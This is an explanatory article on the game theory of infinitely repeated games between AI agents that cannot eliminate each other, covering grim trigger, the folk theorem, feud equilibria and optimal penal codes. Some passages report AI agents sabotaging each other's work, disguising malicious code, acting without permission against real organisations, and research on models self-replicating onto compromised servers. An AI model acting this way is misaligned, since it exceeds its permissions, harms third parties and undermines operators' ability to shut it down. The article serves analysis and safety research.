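# Infinitely repeated games between AI agents that cannot be eliminated

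## The setting: two AI agents that can hurt but not remove each other

An infinitely repeated game models a relationship with no known last round. The same players face the same choice again and again, and each can base its next move on what it has seen of the other's past moves. Economists use the model to study price-fixing between firms, and political scientists use it to study arms races. It also fits two AI systems that have different goals and can damage but not eliminate each other.

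Views differ on what should happen between such a pair. On one view, permanence favours cooperation, because an agent that cheats today has to keep living with the rival it wronged. On another, permanence allows endless punishment, because neither agent can escape and a quarrel that neither can win has no natural stopping point. On a third, the theory allows both outcomes, and predicting which one occurs requires further facts about the agents.

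*Game Theory of the Immortals*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, contains an early, informal version of the question. The poster began with a formula from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. If two players will meet again with probability p, and mutual cooperation gives each a payoff of R per meeting, then an unbroken run of cooperation is worth R/(1 − p) to each player. Among immortal players in a finite group, p approaches 1, so the value of cooperating grows without limit. The poster asked whether rational immortals should therefore cooperate.

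One commenter objected that the next meeting might be too far away to deter cheating. If a player values later rounds less than the present one, even infinitely many future meetings have a finite total value, which can be tiny. Suppose two players meet once every thousand rounds, each values a round at 99% of the round before it, and cooperation yields 3 per meeting. All their future meetings together are then worth about 0.0001 today, too little to deter a player from cheating for an immediate gain of 2. The poster conceded the point. Another commenter observed that a player might also defect if it could prevent the next meeting, for instance by killing or imprisoning the other player, if an early advantage might compound over time, or if the players might forget each other between meetings.

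### What it takes to be impossible to eliminate

The assumption that neither agent can remove the other is less strange for software than it would be for people. An AI agent consists of its weights (the numbers that training produced), a program that runs them, and a harness (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions). These are all files, so anyone with a spare copy can restart the agent after a rival wipes the original. To remove the agent, the rival must find and disable every copy, including those in data centres it cannot reach and backups on disconnected drives.

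Having many copies can make an agent much harder to eliminate. If a rival can destroy any single copy with probability 0.9, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, its chance of destroying all of one hundred copies is 0.9 to the hundredth power, or about 1 in 38,000. But independence is doubtful, because identical copies have identical flaws, and an attack that works on one may work on all of them.

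An agent that cannot be eliminated can still be harmed. A rival can delete some of its copies, occupy the hardware they need, or wreck whatever the agent is working on. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a small example that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, produced in August 2026. Three instances of the same model were each told to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language, and none of them knew at the start that the others existed. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes. The agents attacked each other's work, but no agent's weights were ever at risk.

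The premise that agents cannot be eliminated is an idealisation, and that experiment also shows how far present systems are from it. In many runs one agent ended the conflict by force, revoking the others' access to the machine, which for the purposes of the task comes close to elimination. Human operators have even more power to stop agents. On 28 July 2026 staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving their research systems. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it.

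The assumption that neither agent can be removed is an idealisation, but the evidence has been moving gradually towards it. AISI also measures the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power, passing identity checks and installing itself on new machines. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 such tasks, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them. AISI judged real-world success unlikely at that time and had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. It also cautions that its benchmark tests the component tasks separately, so a model could pass all of them and still fail at the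 whole sequence.

Researchers have since run the whole sequence under easy conditions. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that three freely downloadable Qwen models could each break into a vulnerable server, copy their own weights and harness onto it, and start a replica that attacked the next server. Even the smallest jump in that chain still usually fails. Palisade's linkpost gives a success rate of 33% for one of the smaller models and 6 to 19% for the largest. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 81%, but it was copying Qwen's weights rather than its own.

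Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, who concluded that the world is nearing a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. It also quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who was less impressed. The researchers had planted the weaknesses deliberately, and he compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every captured machine would be easy to notice.

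Size is also the obstacle in Anthropic's own tests, published on 12 October 2026. A very large model, GLM-5.2, spread a working AI server across all eight simulated household devices in four out of five trials, but it ran on a separate machine throughout and installed a far smaller model. Tom's Hardware points out in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* that nobody has shown a small model replicating by itself on cheap hardware. Anthropic expects that small models could do so by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and warns that such a replicator would have no central switch-off point, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Some experts in The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* called this "vendor exaggeration".

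None of these tests pits a spreading agent against an equally capable rival that is trying to erase it, which is the situation the premise describes. An agent can also survive a rival without replicating itself. If a company or government keeps offline backups of its agent, a rival agent has no way to delete them. The owner can still switch the agent off, but the game between the two agents only requires that the rival can't.

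### The single round

The *stage game* is the single round that the agents repeat. In this example, two agents share a pool of computing power. In each round, they choose simultaneously whether to keep to the agreed share (cooperate) or take more (defect). If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

These numbers make the round a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma. Clifton (2020) sets out the formal conditions for a social dilemma in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems. Mutual cooperation must be better for an agent than mutual defection (3 against 1), being the lone cooperator (3 against 0), and taking turns at exploiting each other (3 against an average of 2.5). There must also be some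 temptation to defect, out of greed (5 instead of 3 when the other agent cooperates) or fear (1 instead of 0 when the other agent defects).

A third action, attack, lets an agent sabotage the other's work. The attacker's payoff is 1 lower than if it had defected, because sabotage takes effort, and the victim's is 3 lower than if the other agent had defected. Clifton makes the same assumption about threats in general, that carrying one out also hurts the agent that does it. Attacking a cooperator therefore gives the attacker 5 − 1 = 4 and the cooperator 0 − 3 = −3. The full table below lists the row agent's payoff first.

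| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, 4 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Attack** | 4, −3 | 0, −2 | −3, −3 |

Defecting has the highest payoff in every column: 5 against a cooperator, 1 against a defector, and −2 against an attacker. Two agents that met only once would therefore both defect. Neither would attack, because an attack reduces the attacker's own payoff by 1 whatever the other agent does. Attacking makes sense only if it can influence later rounds.

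An agent's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. Without the attack action, the agent's best reply earns 5 if the rival cooperates and 1 if the rival defects, so the minmax payoff is 1. With attack available, the minmax payoff falls to −2, because the best reply to an attacker is to defect, which earns −2. The rival cannot push it lower by mixing actions at random, because defecting is still the best reply to every mixture and earns at least −2 against each action.

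An agent that always defects can guarantee itself 1 per round in the game without attacks, but only −2 in the game with them. Part of the premise is that an agent cannot leave the relationship for a payoff of 0. If it could, it would never accept −2 per round.

### The same round, played for ever

Comparing endless streams of payoffs requires a *discount factor*, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It combines time preference with the chance that the interaction continues. If an agent values a payoff in the next round at 95% of the same payoff now, and sees a 95% chance that the next round takes place, its δ is about 0.9. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer leaves out time preference and treats δ as the probability that the game continues.

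This definition accounts for some of the ways the premise is unrealistic. For example, a 1% chance each round that an operator shuts down the game, whatever the agents do, multiplies δ by 0.99. *Elimination*, the permanent removal of a player from the game, is different when the rival can cause it, because ending the game is then one of the rival's moves.

With δ = 0.9, permanent cooperation gives a discounted total of 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30. The *average payoff* is this total multiplied by (1 − δ), here 30 × 0.1 = 3, which puts it on the same scale as the payoff from one round.

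A strategy is a complete plan for what to do after every possible history. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so it answers one attack with one attack. *Grim trigger* cooperates until it observes a defection or an attack, and then defects forever. Against a grim-trigger player with δ = 0.9, an agent that defects from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Its discounted total is 14 and its discounted average is 1.4, less than half of what it would have earned by cooperating.

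When both agents play grim trigger at that level of patience, neither gains by changing its plan alone, so the pair of plans is a *Nash equilibrium*. Another is for both agents to always defect. Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that the agents would not want to carry out. Suppose both agents plan to cooperate until one defects and then to attack each other for ever. This threat deters both from defecting. But if one did defect, each agent would get −3 a round by attacking when it could get −2 by defecting, so neither would want to follow the plan. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats because its strategies must remain best replies after every possible history. Grim trigger meets this requirement, since defecting is the best reply to a rival that will defect for ever.

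Credible threats can also sustain a *feud equilibrium*, in which both agents keep harming each other, at some loss to themselves, because stopping alone would be punished. In one example, both agents attack in the first round. After a round in which both attacked, they merely defect for one round, then attack again. If either agent fails to attack when an attack is due, the next round is another attack round instead of a pause. Each agent's payoffs alternate between −3 and 1, starting with −3, for a discounted average of about −1.1 when δ = 0.9. An agent that skips an attack alone saves 1 in that round but loses about 1.9 in discounted later payoffs, so it keeps attacking.

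Clifton lists three of the usual explanations for why rational parties fight, taken from the political scientist James Fearon: they cannot commit to a settlement, they have private information about their strength, or they are fighting over something they cannot divide. The feud can occur without any of these conditions. The agents know everything about each other, and lasting cooperation would also be self-enforcing at the same δ. They keep fighting because each expects the other to.

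Cooperation at 3 each and a feud at −1.1 each can thus both be equilibria of the same game. The *folk theorem* generalises this to say that, if the agents are patient enough, any feasible payoffs above every player's minmax payoff can arise in equilibrium. Feasible payoffs are those the agents can reach by some sequence or mixture of the cells in the table. Adding the attack action reduces the lower bound on an agent's average equilibrium payoff from 1 to −2.

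All of this assumes that the agents see each other's moves correctly and immediately. *Monitoring* is what players observe of each other's actions, and it is perfect if there are no errors. It is public if both agents read the same unreliable signal, such as a shared log that sometimes records a power failure as sabotage. It is private if each agent has only its own unreliable log, so that one may believe in an attack the other knows nothing about. The problem is practical, since some of the agents in Anthropic's experiment disguised their malicious code as the work of another agent.

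The model also assumes that punishments, once begun, are never called off. Two grim-trigger players that have fallen into mutual defection get 1 per round forever, though both would be better off agreeing to resume cooperation, which gives each of them 3. An equilibrium is *renegotiation-proof* if the players would not jointly prefer to cancel its punishments. Grim trigger fails that test, which weakens cooperation from the start of the game because an agent that expects to be forgiven has much less reason not to defect.

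## The case that permanence favours cooperation, and the patience it requires

A known end to a repeated prisoner's dilemma undermines cooperation. In the last round nobody can punish a defection, so both players defect. Both foresee this, so they also defect in the second-to-last round, where nothing they do can change what happens in the last. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With a fixed and commonly known end, mutual defection throughout is the only equilibrium, even if the end is a million rounds away. Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, gave this result as his reason for modelling long relationships as infinite. He granted that an infinite planning horizon is unrealistic, but used it to approximate a relationship without a known end.

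Two agents that cannot eliminate each other have no known last round, unless someone else sets one, so there is always a later round in which to punish a cheat. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) has players keep to an agreed outcome until somebody departs from it, then play the single-round equilibrium for ever. If they discount the future little enough, this plan sustains any outcome that gives each of them more than the single-round equilibrium. In the running example, the plan is grim trigger, the agreed outcome is cooperation at 3 each, and the single-round equilibrium is mutual defection at 1 each.

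The argument assumes very little about the agents. They need not trust each other, share values or have a court to enforce their agreements. Each cooperates because it expects that cheating would bring retaliation and leave it worse off. If that threat works, neither ever has to carry it out. Permanence also removes the one sure way to escape retaliation, which is to eliminate the agent that would retaliate.

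In addition to his formula for the value of repeated cooperation, Axelrod provided evidence from simulation. In 1981 he and the biologist William Hamilton published the results of computer tournaments in which strategies played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that connects game theory with machine learning, summarises the finding that simple strategies that reciprocate did better against a varied population than either unconditional cooperation or unconditional defection.

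### How patient the agents must be

Suppose both agents play grim trigger. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − δ). If it cheats, its best option is to defect, since an attack earns only 4 and provokes the same response. It then earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

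Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Cheating gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, and at δ = 1/2 the discounted losses add up to exactly 2.

The better choice switches abruptly at the threshold. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 in total and defecting 5.67, while at δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. Garrido-Merchán works through the same payoffs and warns people who train AI agents by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), where the discount factor is a number set in a configuration file. If their agents defect at 0.4 and cooperate at 0.6, they may have measured only the threshold and learned nothing about their training method.

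Sustaining cooperation through tit-for-tat requires more patience. Against a tit-for-tat player, an agent can defect once, earning 5 instead of 3, and then cooperate while the other player retaliates, earning 0 instead of 3. Both then cooperate again. The agent gains 2 now and loses 3 one round later, so it gains overall if 2 is more than 3δ, or δ is below 2/3. In that case, it also gains by defecting again each time both are back to cooperating. At δ = 0.6, an agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns a total of about 7.8, against 7.5 for steady cooperation and 6.5 for steady defection.

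Tit-for-tat has the higher threshold because it punishes for only one round. Grim trigger takes less from the cheat in each round (2 instead of 3) but continues forever. At δ = 1/2, the cheat's discounted losses total 2 under grim trigger, enough to cancel its gain, but only 1.5 under tit-for-tat. A mild punishment can deter only an agent that gives the next round nearly as much weight as the current one.

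Tit-for-tat has a further weakness at high δ, because the agent that is supposed to punish a defection does better by forgiving it. Suppose one agent has just defected alone. If both now follow tit-for-tat, the injured agent defects while the other cooperates, then they swap roles, and they keep alternating forever. The injured agent receives 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which averages about 2.6 when δ = 0.9. It would get 3 in every round if it overlooked the defection. So at δ = 0.9 tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. Neither agent gains by defecting if it believes the other will retaliate, but each has reason to doubt that the other will.

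### The folk theorem and its proof

The folk theorem covers more outcomes than Friedman's plan, which covers only those that beat the single-round equilibrium. It is called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. In the proof of its oldest version, if a player deviates, the others hold it to its minmax payoff for ever. If the players are patient enough, no one-time gain outweighs that punishment. But the result is only a Nash equilibrium, because punishing may also hurt the punishers, as it would if they had to attack each other for ever.

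Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that, with two players and perfect monitoring, credible threats can sustain the same payoffs as threats that players would not carry out. For any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minmax payoff, there is a level of patience below 1 such that, for every δ above it, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those payoffs. The proof assumes that players can coordinate using a shared random signal, such as a public coin toss. Without one, they can get as close as they like to the target payoffs by rotating among the cells of the payoff table.

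The hard part is making punishment worthwhile for the punisher. An earlier solution, by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley and separately by Rubinstein, assumed players who do not discount future payoffs. They punish a deviator just long enough to wipe out its gain. Anyone who fails to punish is punished in turn, as is anyone who fails to carry out that punishment, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which this stops working as soon as players discount. The punisher loses 2 per round, while the deviator gets 0. The punisher therefore needs a stronger threat behind it than the deviator did, whoever carries out that threat needs a stronger one still, and the sequence never ends. Players who don't discount can always make the next punishment longer, but with discounting the extra rounds are so far off that they add almost nothing to the threat.

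Fudenberg and Maskin's own construction has both players punish each other at the same time, and it uses the same punishment for every offence:

1. Play the agreed actions as long as both players did so in the previous round.
2. After any deviation, both players use their minmax action against each other for a fixed number of rounds, and then return to the agreed actions.
3. If either player deviates during the punishment, start the punishment again from its first round.

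In the running example the minmax action is attack, and one round of it is enough punishment to deter defection. An agent that defects from cooperation gains 2. In the next round both agents attack, so it gets −3 instead of 3, a loss of 6, and then cooperation resumes. Defecting is unprofitable if 6δ is at least 2, that is, if δ is at least 1/3. An agent that defects when it is supposed to attack gains 1, but the punishment starts over, so it gets −3 instead of 3 in the following round. This is unprofitable if 6δ is at least 1. Any δ of 1/3 or more therefore satisfies both conditions.

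The agents keep attacking because cooperation follows, and this limits how long a punishment can last. At δ = 0.9, they would go through with up to 17 rounds of mutual attack. With 18 rounds, cooperation would be too far off to justify the attacks, and each agent would do better by defecting, which would save it 1 per round.

The threshold of 1/3 is lower than grim trigger's 1/2. Giving both agents the means to hurt each other thus makes cooperation possible between agents that would otherwise be too impatient for it, because a harsher punishment deters at a lower δ. (The same means also make much worse equilibria possible.)

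With three or more players, the result can fail. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs, so nobody can punish one without punishing all. They restore the theorem by requiring that players' payoffs can vary independently enough for the group to reward those who punish.

The strategies also require memory. As Garrido-Merchán points out, an agent whose behaviour ignores the past can sustain only the single-round equilibrium, whatever its δ. Grim trigger needs only one bit of memory, to record whether anybody has defected yet.

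### What sets δ for an agent that cannot be eliminated

An agent's δ is lower the more likely the interaction is to end, and invulnerability only prevents a rival from ending it by force. The agent's developer may still replace it with a successor model, retraining may change its goals, or the two agents may lose contact, for instance because one moves to hardware that the other has no use for.

Whether a replacement ends the game depends on what passes to the successor. If the new model has the same goals and keeps the records of past rounds, the game goes on much as it does between two firms when one changes its manager. If the new model has different goals, the present agent has no stake in the rounds its successor plays. An agent that expects its rival to be replaced soon also has less reason to avoid defecting, because a new model that has no record of the defection will not punish it.

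Suppose the agents play one round a month, and each year there is a 20% chance that a replacement ends the game. The game's chance of surviving a given month is then the twelfth root of 0.8, or about 0.98. If each of the two agents separately has a 20% chance of being replaced, the game's yearly chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and its monthly chance is about 0.96. Even with a 90% yearly chance of replacement, the monthly chance of survival is 0.83. All of these are far above the thresholds for cooperation.

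The 20% is only an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend much on it, because the length of a round matters more. At the same yearly risk, one round a day gives a δ of about 0.9994 and one round an hour gives about 0.99997. Software agents that compete for computing power could plausibly interact that often. The risk becomes a problem only if rounds are years apart:

| Response to a defection | What it costs the defector | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Longest gap between rounds at 20% yearly risk |
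|---|---|---|---|
| One round of mutual attack | 6, once | 1/3 | 4.9 years |
| Grim trigger | 2 in every later round | 1/2 | 3.1 years |
| Tit-for-tat | 3, once | 2/3 | 1.8 years |

The first catch is that the rival may be slow to respond. If a grim-trigger player takes k rounds to notice a defection, the cheat gains 2 per round for k rounds before being punished, and cooperation requires δ^k to be at least 1/2. Playing a thousand rounds an hour doesn't help if the rival checks its logs only once every four years. Conitzer notes that models of repeated games commonly assume instant punishment. He and Catherine Moon dropped that assumption for agents on a network, where news of a defection spreads with a delay. In their experiments on random networks, the outcome shifted sharply between complete cooperation and complete defection.

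Faster rounds also help only if they reduce the gain from defecting. When the agents are dividing a flow of computing power, an hourly round puts only an hour's worth at stake, so every payoff in the table shrinks in proportion. But an agent that steals a rival's research keeps the whole gain, however short the round. If one defection brings a one-time gain of 200 instead of 2, and the defector still loses 2 in every later round, δ must be at least 0.990. At 20% yearly risk, daily rounds reach that threshold but monthly rounds do not.

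An announced replacement date harms cooperation more than an uncertain one. If both agents know that one of them will be replaced on 1 March, and that its successor will not continue the relationship, their game has a known last round, and cooperation unravels from that round backwards. Fudenberg and Maskin also showed how cooperation can survive a known last round. Suppose each agent thinks there is a small chance that the other is built to cooperate until someone defects and to defect from then on, rather than to optimise. In a long enough game, even fully self-interested agents will then cooperate until near the end, because they gain by keeping such a partner cooperating. This is only weak support for cooperation, because by varying the kind of irrational partner the agents suspect, Fudenberg and Maskin could support nearly every payoff that the infinite game allows.

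### Agents that differ in patience

The calculations so far assume that both agents have the same δ, but there is no particular reason to expect this of systems built by different developers. Under grim trigger, each agent's own δ must be at least 1/2, so whether cooperation holds depends on the less patient agent.

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) showed in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* that two players who differ in patience can also both gain by moving payoffs across time, as a borrower and a lender do. Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, describes the efficient arrangement as favouring the impatient player first and the patient player later.

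In the running example, suppose agent A has a δ of 0.99 and agent B a δ of 0.9. For the first ten rounds A cooperates while B defects, so B gets 5 per round and A gets 0. They then switch roles permanently. B's average payoff is about 3.3, because its discounting puts most of the weight on the first ten rounds, and A's is about 4.5. Both averages are higher than the 3 each would get from steady cooperation, even though the two payoffs in each round add up to 5 instead of 6.

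The difficulty comes in round eleven, when B has had its share and faces 0 per round for ever. If attacks are impossible, B can guarantee itself 1 per round by defecting, so it will quit. Lehrer and Pauzner found that some trades fail in this way no matter how patient the players are. Each player has to expect more than its minmax payoff from every point in the plan onward, not only on average from the start. With attacks available, B's minmax payoff is −2, and the threat of a single round of mutual attack after any departure is enough to hold both agents to the plan. The threat that protects cooperation can therefore also protect an arrangement in which one agent exploits the other for ever, although B would have agreed to this one at the outset.

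People do make such trades. *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants with different discount factors played infinitely repeated coordination games. When the difference was large, trades over time were common. Even a small difference significantly reduced coordination failures, because it gave participants an obvious rule for who should benefit first. Those games lacked the prisoner's dilemma's temptation to cheat, so the result is better evidence of how agents might choose between cooperative arrangements than of whether they would keep to them.

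### Agents that do not know each other's patience

An agent may have little idea when its rival's developer plans to release a new model. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, asked how much of the folk theorem still holds if the same strategies must be an equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ, so that no one needs to know its exact value. They named these equilibria after the mathematician David Blackwell, who had applied the same requirement to decisions by a single agent.

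Under perfect monitoring, this requirement rules out very little. Grim trigger meets it, because it is an equilibrium at every δ from 1/2 upwards, and so does the plan with one round of mutual attack. The exceptions arise when punishers have to randomise. In some games, the only way to hold a player to its minmax payoff is to mix two actions unpredictably, and a punisher will do that only if both actions are worth the same to it. If one gives a higher immediate payoff, the equilibrium has to compensate the punisher later for choosing the other. The right amount of compensation depends on δ, so an amount that works at δ = 0.95 is wrong at δ = 0.96.

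Cavounidis and colleagues therefore allow punishers to mix only actions that give them equal payoffs in the current round. This raises the lowest payoff that punishers can force on a player, from 1/2 to 3/4 in one of their examples. The restriction changes nothing in the running example, because the harshest punishment there is to attack, with no mixing.

Tit-for-tat does worse on this test. Cavounidis and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Kalai, Samet and Stanford about equilibria in which at least one player responds only to the other's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an equilibrium can be robust to small changes in δ only if it is mutual defection. An agent unsure of its rival's patience should keep track of who defected first, which tit-for-tat does not do.

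### Agents that do not discount at all

Even if patience helps, an immortal agent that weighs all rounds equally may not be the ideal partner. Its total payoff would be infinite, so theorists have to compare streams of payoffs in some other way. In a 1976 manuscript, Aumann and Shapley used the long-run average per round. By that measure, no finite stretch of rounds matters. A million rounds of mutual attack followed by permanent cooperation average 3 per round, the same as cooperation from the start.

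This makes threats easy to believe, since punishing for any finite time doesn't reduce the punisher's overall payoff. The agents also have no reason to avoid a million rounds of conflict, provided that it ends eventually.

Rubinstein considered it a drawback that finite periods don't count, and used the *overtaking criterion* instead. Under this criterion, one stream of payoffs is better than another if its running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. Cooperation from the start is then better than the million-round war, because its running total ends up six million ahead. Punishing now lowers the punisher's own payoff, but Rubinstein proved that the players can still sustain any constant outcome that gives each of them more than its minmax payoff. An agent that stops punishing early is itself punished, and the more rounds it skipped, the longer its punishment lasts.

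Discounting agents approach the same indifference as δ nears 1. At δ = 0.9999, a feud of 100 rounds at −3 each, followed by permanent cooperation, lowers an agent's average payoff only from 3 to about 2.94. A high δ therefore strengthens the threat of endless punishment while reducing how much a hundred rounds of actual punishment matter to the agent.

### From possible to likely

The folk theorem establishes that patient agents can cooperate in equilibrium, but not that they will. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every δ, since neither agent can gain by cooperating alone with a rival that will never respond. Raising δ from 0.2 to 0.98 makes cooperation possible without making mutual defection any less stable.

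Lopsided outcomes can also be equilibria. Garrido-Merchán calculates that, even without attacks, patient agents can be in an equilibrium where one averages 4.3 per round and the other 1.01, barely more than it would get from permanent mutual defection. He concludes that saying two agents reached an equilibrium of this game "conveys almost nothing". Rubinstein found that requiring threats to be credible changes the possible constant outcomes only marginally.

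Axelrod's tournaments do not establish that permanence favours cooperation, because a strategy's score depends on the strategies it meets. Reciprocators did well in a varied population that included others willing to cooperate. A lone tit-for-tat player among agents that always defect loses 1 point in its first meeting with each of them and then defects too.

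## The case that permanence allows punishment without end

Under the folk theorem, a miserable outcome has to meet the same two conditions as a good one. It must be feasible, and it must give every player at least its minmax payoff. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, call it obvious that any equilibrium meets these conditions. Surprisingly, the conditions are also nearly sufficient when players are patient. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in a synthesis of such theorems, describe the resulting set of outcomes as "essentially unrestricted".

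In the running example, the range extends down to −2 per round, which is 3 less than the agents would get by defecting forever and 5 less than they would get by cooperating. Agents can reach the bottom of that range without malice or mistakes. Permanence supports cooperation because there is always a later round in which to punish an agent that departs from the plan, and the same threat can keep agents at war if war is the plan.

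### A feud that neither agent can leave alone

In the feud equilibrium described earlier, the agents alternate between war rounds, in which both attack, and truces, in which both defect. If either agent does not attack in a war round, another war round follows instead of a truce. A truce is always followed by war, whatever the agents did during the truce.

Suppose one agent considers holding back in the first round and following the rules from then on. Its best alternative to attacking is to defect, which earns −2 instead of −3. Its payoffs in the first five rounds would be:

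| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks as planned** | −3 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| **Holds back once** | −2 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 1 |

Holding back gains 1 at once but postpones the truce. The agent is then 4 worse off in round 2, 4 better off in round 3, 4 worse off in round 4, and so on. The discounted sum of these later differences is a loss of

4δ − 4δ² + 4δ³ − … = 4δ/(1 + δ).

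The agent keeps attacking if this loss is at least 1, which means 4δ ≥ 1 + δ, or δ ≥ 1/3. In a truce round neither agent gains by deviating, because defecting is already its best reply and war follows whatever it does. These two checks show that the feud is subgame perfect, because past moves affect the plan only by determining whether the next round is war or truce.

The discounted average payoff is (δ − 3)/(1 + δ), which is about −1.1 at δ = 0.9 and approaches −1 as the agents become more patient. Two agents with a δ of 0.4 could sustain the feud but could not cooperate through grim trigger, which requires a δ of at least 1/2. They could still cooperate by threatening one round of mutual attack, which also requires a δ of at least 1/3. Greater patience doesn't end the feud, because the more an agent cares about later rounds, the more it loses by postponing the truce.

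### How much war the agents can sustain

Attacking in every round cannot be an equilibrium, because it gives each agent −3 per round and either agent can guarantee itself −2 by always defecting. The same guarantee limits how often the agents can fight in any other feud. If they fight in a share f of the rounds and keep a truce in the rest, each averages −3f + (1 − f), or 1 − 4f, which exceeds −2 only if f is below three quarters.

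Very patient agents can get close to that limit. Suppose the agents follow a longer cycle of war and truce rounds, and any skipped attack restarts the cycle. An agent that never attacks then faces war forever and gets −2 in every round. Following the plan is therefore worthwhile if the discounted average payoff from the start of the cycle is at least −2.

| Cycle | Share of rounds at war | Average payoff of very patient agents | Lowest δ that sustains it |
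|---|---|---|---|
| One war round, one truce | 50% | −1 | 0.33 |
| Two war rounds, one truce | 67% | −1.67 | 0.77 |
| Three war rounds and a truce, three times over, then two war rounds and a truce | 73% | −1.93 | 0.965 |

Harsher cycles require more patient agents because the agents fight only to reach the truces, which are rarer in these cycles. But a δ of 0.965 isn't extreme for software. If the game has a 20% chance of ending each year, agents that play one round a month have a δ of about 0.98.

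### The worst credible punishment

In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) showed that if players discount the future and don't randomise, any course of play that some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces can also be supported by a plan with one intended path and one punishment path per player, or three paths for two agents. If a player departs from any of these paths, including its own punishment, that player's punishment path starts from the beginning. The plan therefore doesn't need a different punishment for every offence, another for every refusal to punish, and so on without limit.

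With discounting, each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the threat of being moved to that equilibrium doesn't deter an offence, no credible threat will, so the plan can use it for every offence. Abreu called the collection of these equilibria, one for each player, an *optimal penal code*. It avoids the problem, described earlier, of punishers who need ever stronger threats behind them, because a punisher that shirks becomes the next one to be punished.

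In the running example, the optimal penal code punishes agent A by having agent B attack and A defect in every round, forever. A has no better reply, and it gets −2 per round, its minmax payoff, so no equilibrium could be worse for it. B gets 0 per round by attacking and could get 1 by defecting instead, but if it defects, the roles swap permanently and B gets −2 in every later round. B therefore keeps attacking if the loss of 2 in every later round is at least as large as the one-time gain of 1, after discounting. This requires 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which again gives δ ≥ 1/3.

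In this equilibrium, one agent punishes another by attacking it forever. Attacking lowers its own payoff and wins it nothing, but it would become the target if it stopped. The attacks don't have to follow an offence. Because this pattern is an equilibrium in its own right, the agents could play this way from the first round.

Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes, works through an example of Abreu's that shows why anyone would want such harsh punishments. Two firms earn 10 each per period if both restrict their output. A firm that cheats by producing more earns 15 that period, and ordinary competition earns them 7 each. Ray compares four ways of deterring the cheat:

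| Punishment | Lowest δ that sustains restricted output |
|---|---|
| Ordinary competition forever | 5/8 (0.625) |
| Both firms flood the market for one period, losing 15 each, then restrict output again | 3/5 (0.600) |
| The other firm floods the market for one period, then produces a medium amount forever while the cheat restricts its output | 4/7 (0.571) |
| The other firm floods the market forever while the cheat restricts its output | 8/15 (0.533) |

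The last punishment holds the cheating firm to 0, its minmax payoff, while the punisher earns 7. Each punishment further down the table lets less patient firms cooperate, but each is itself an equilibrium in which some firm does badly. Ray remarks that a theory meant to explain cooperation also explains why players "might fare even worse than one-shot Nash", the equilibrium of a single round.

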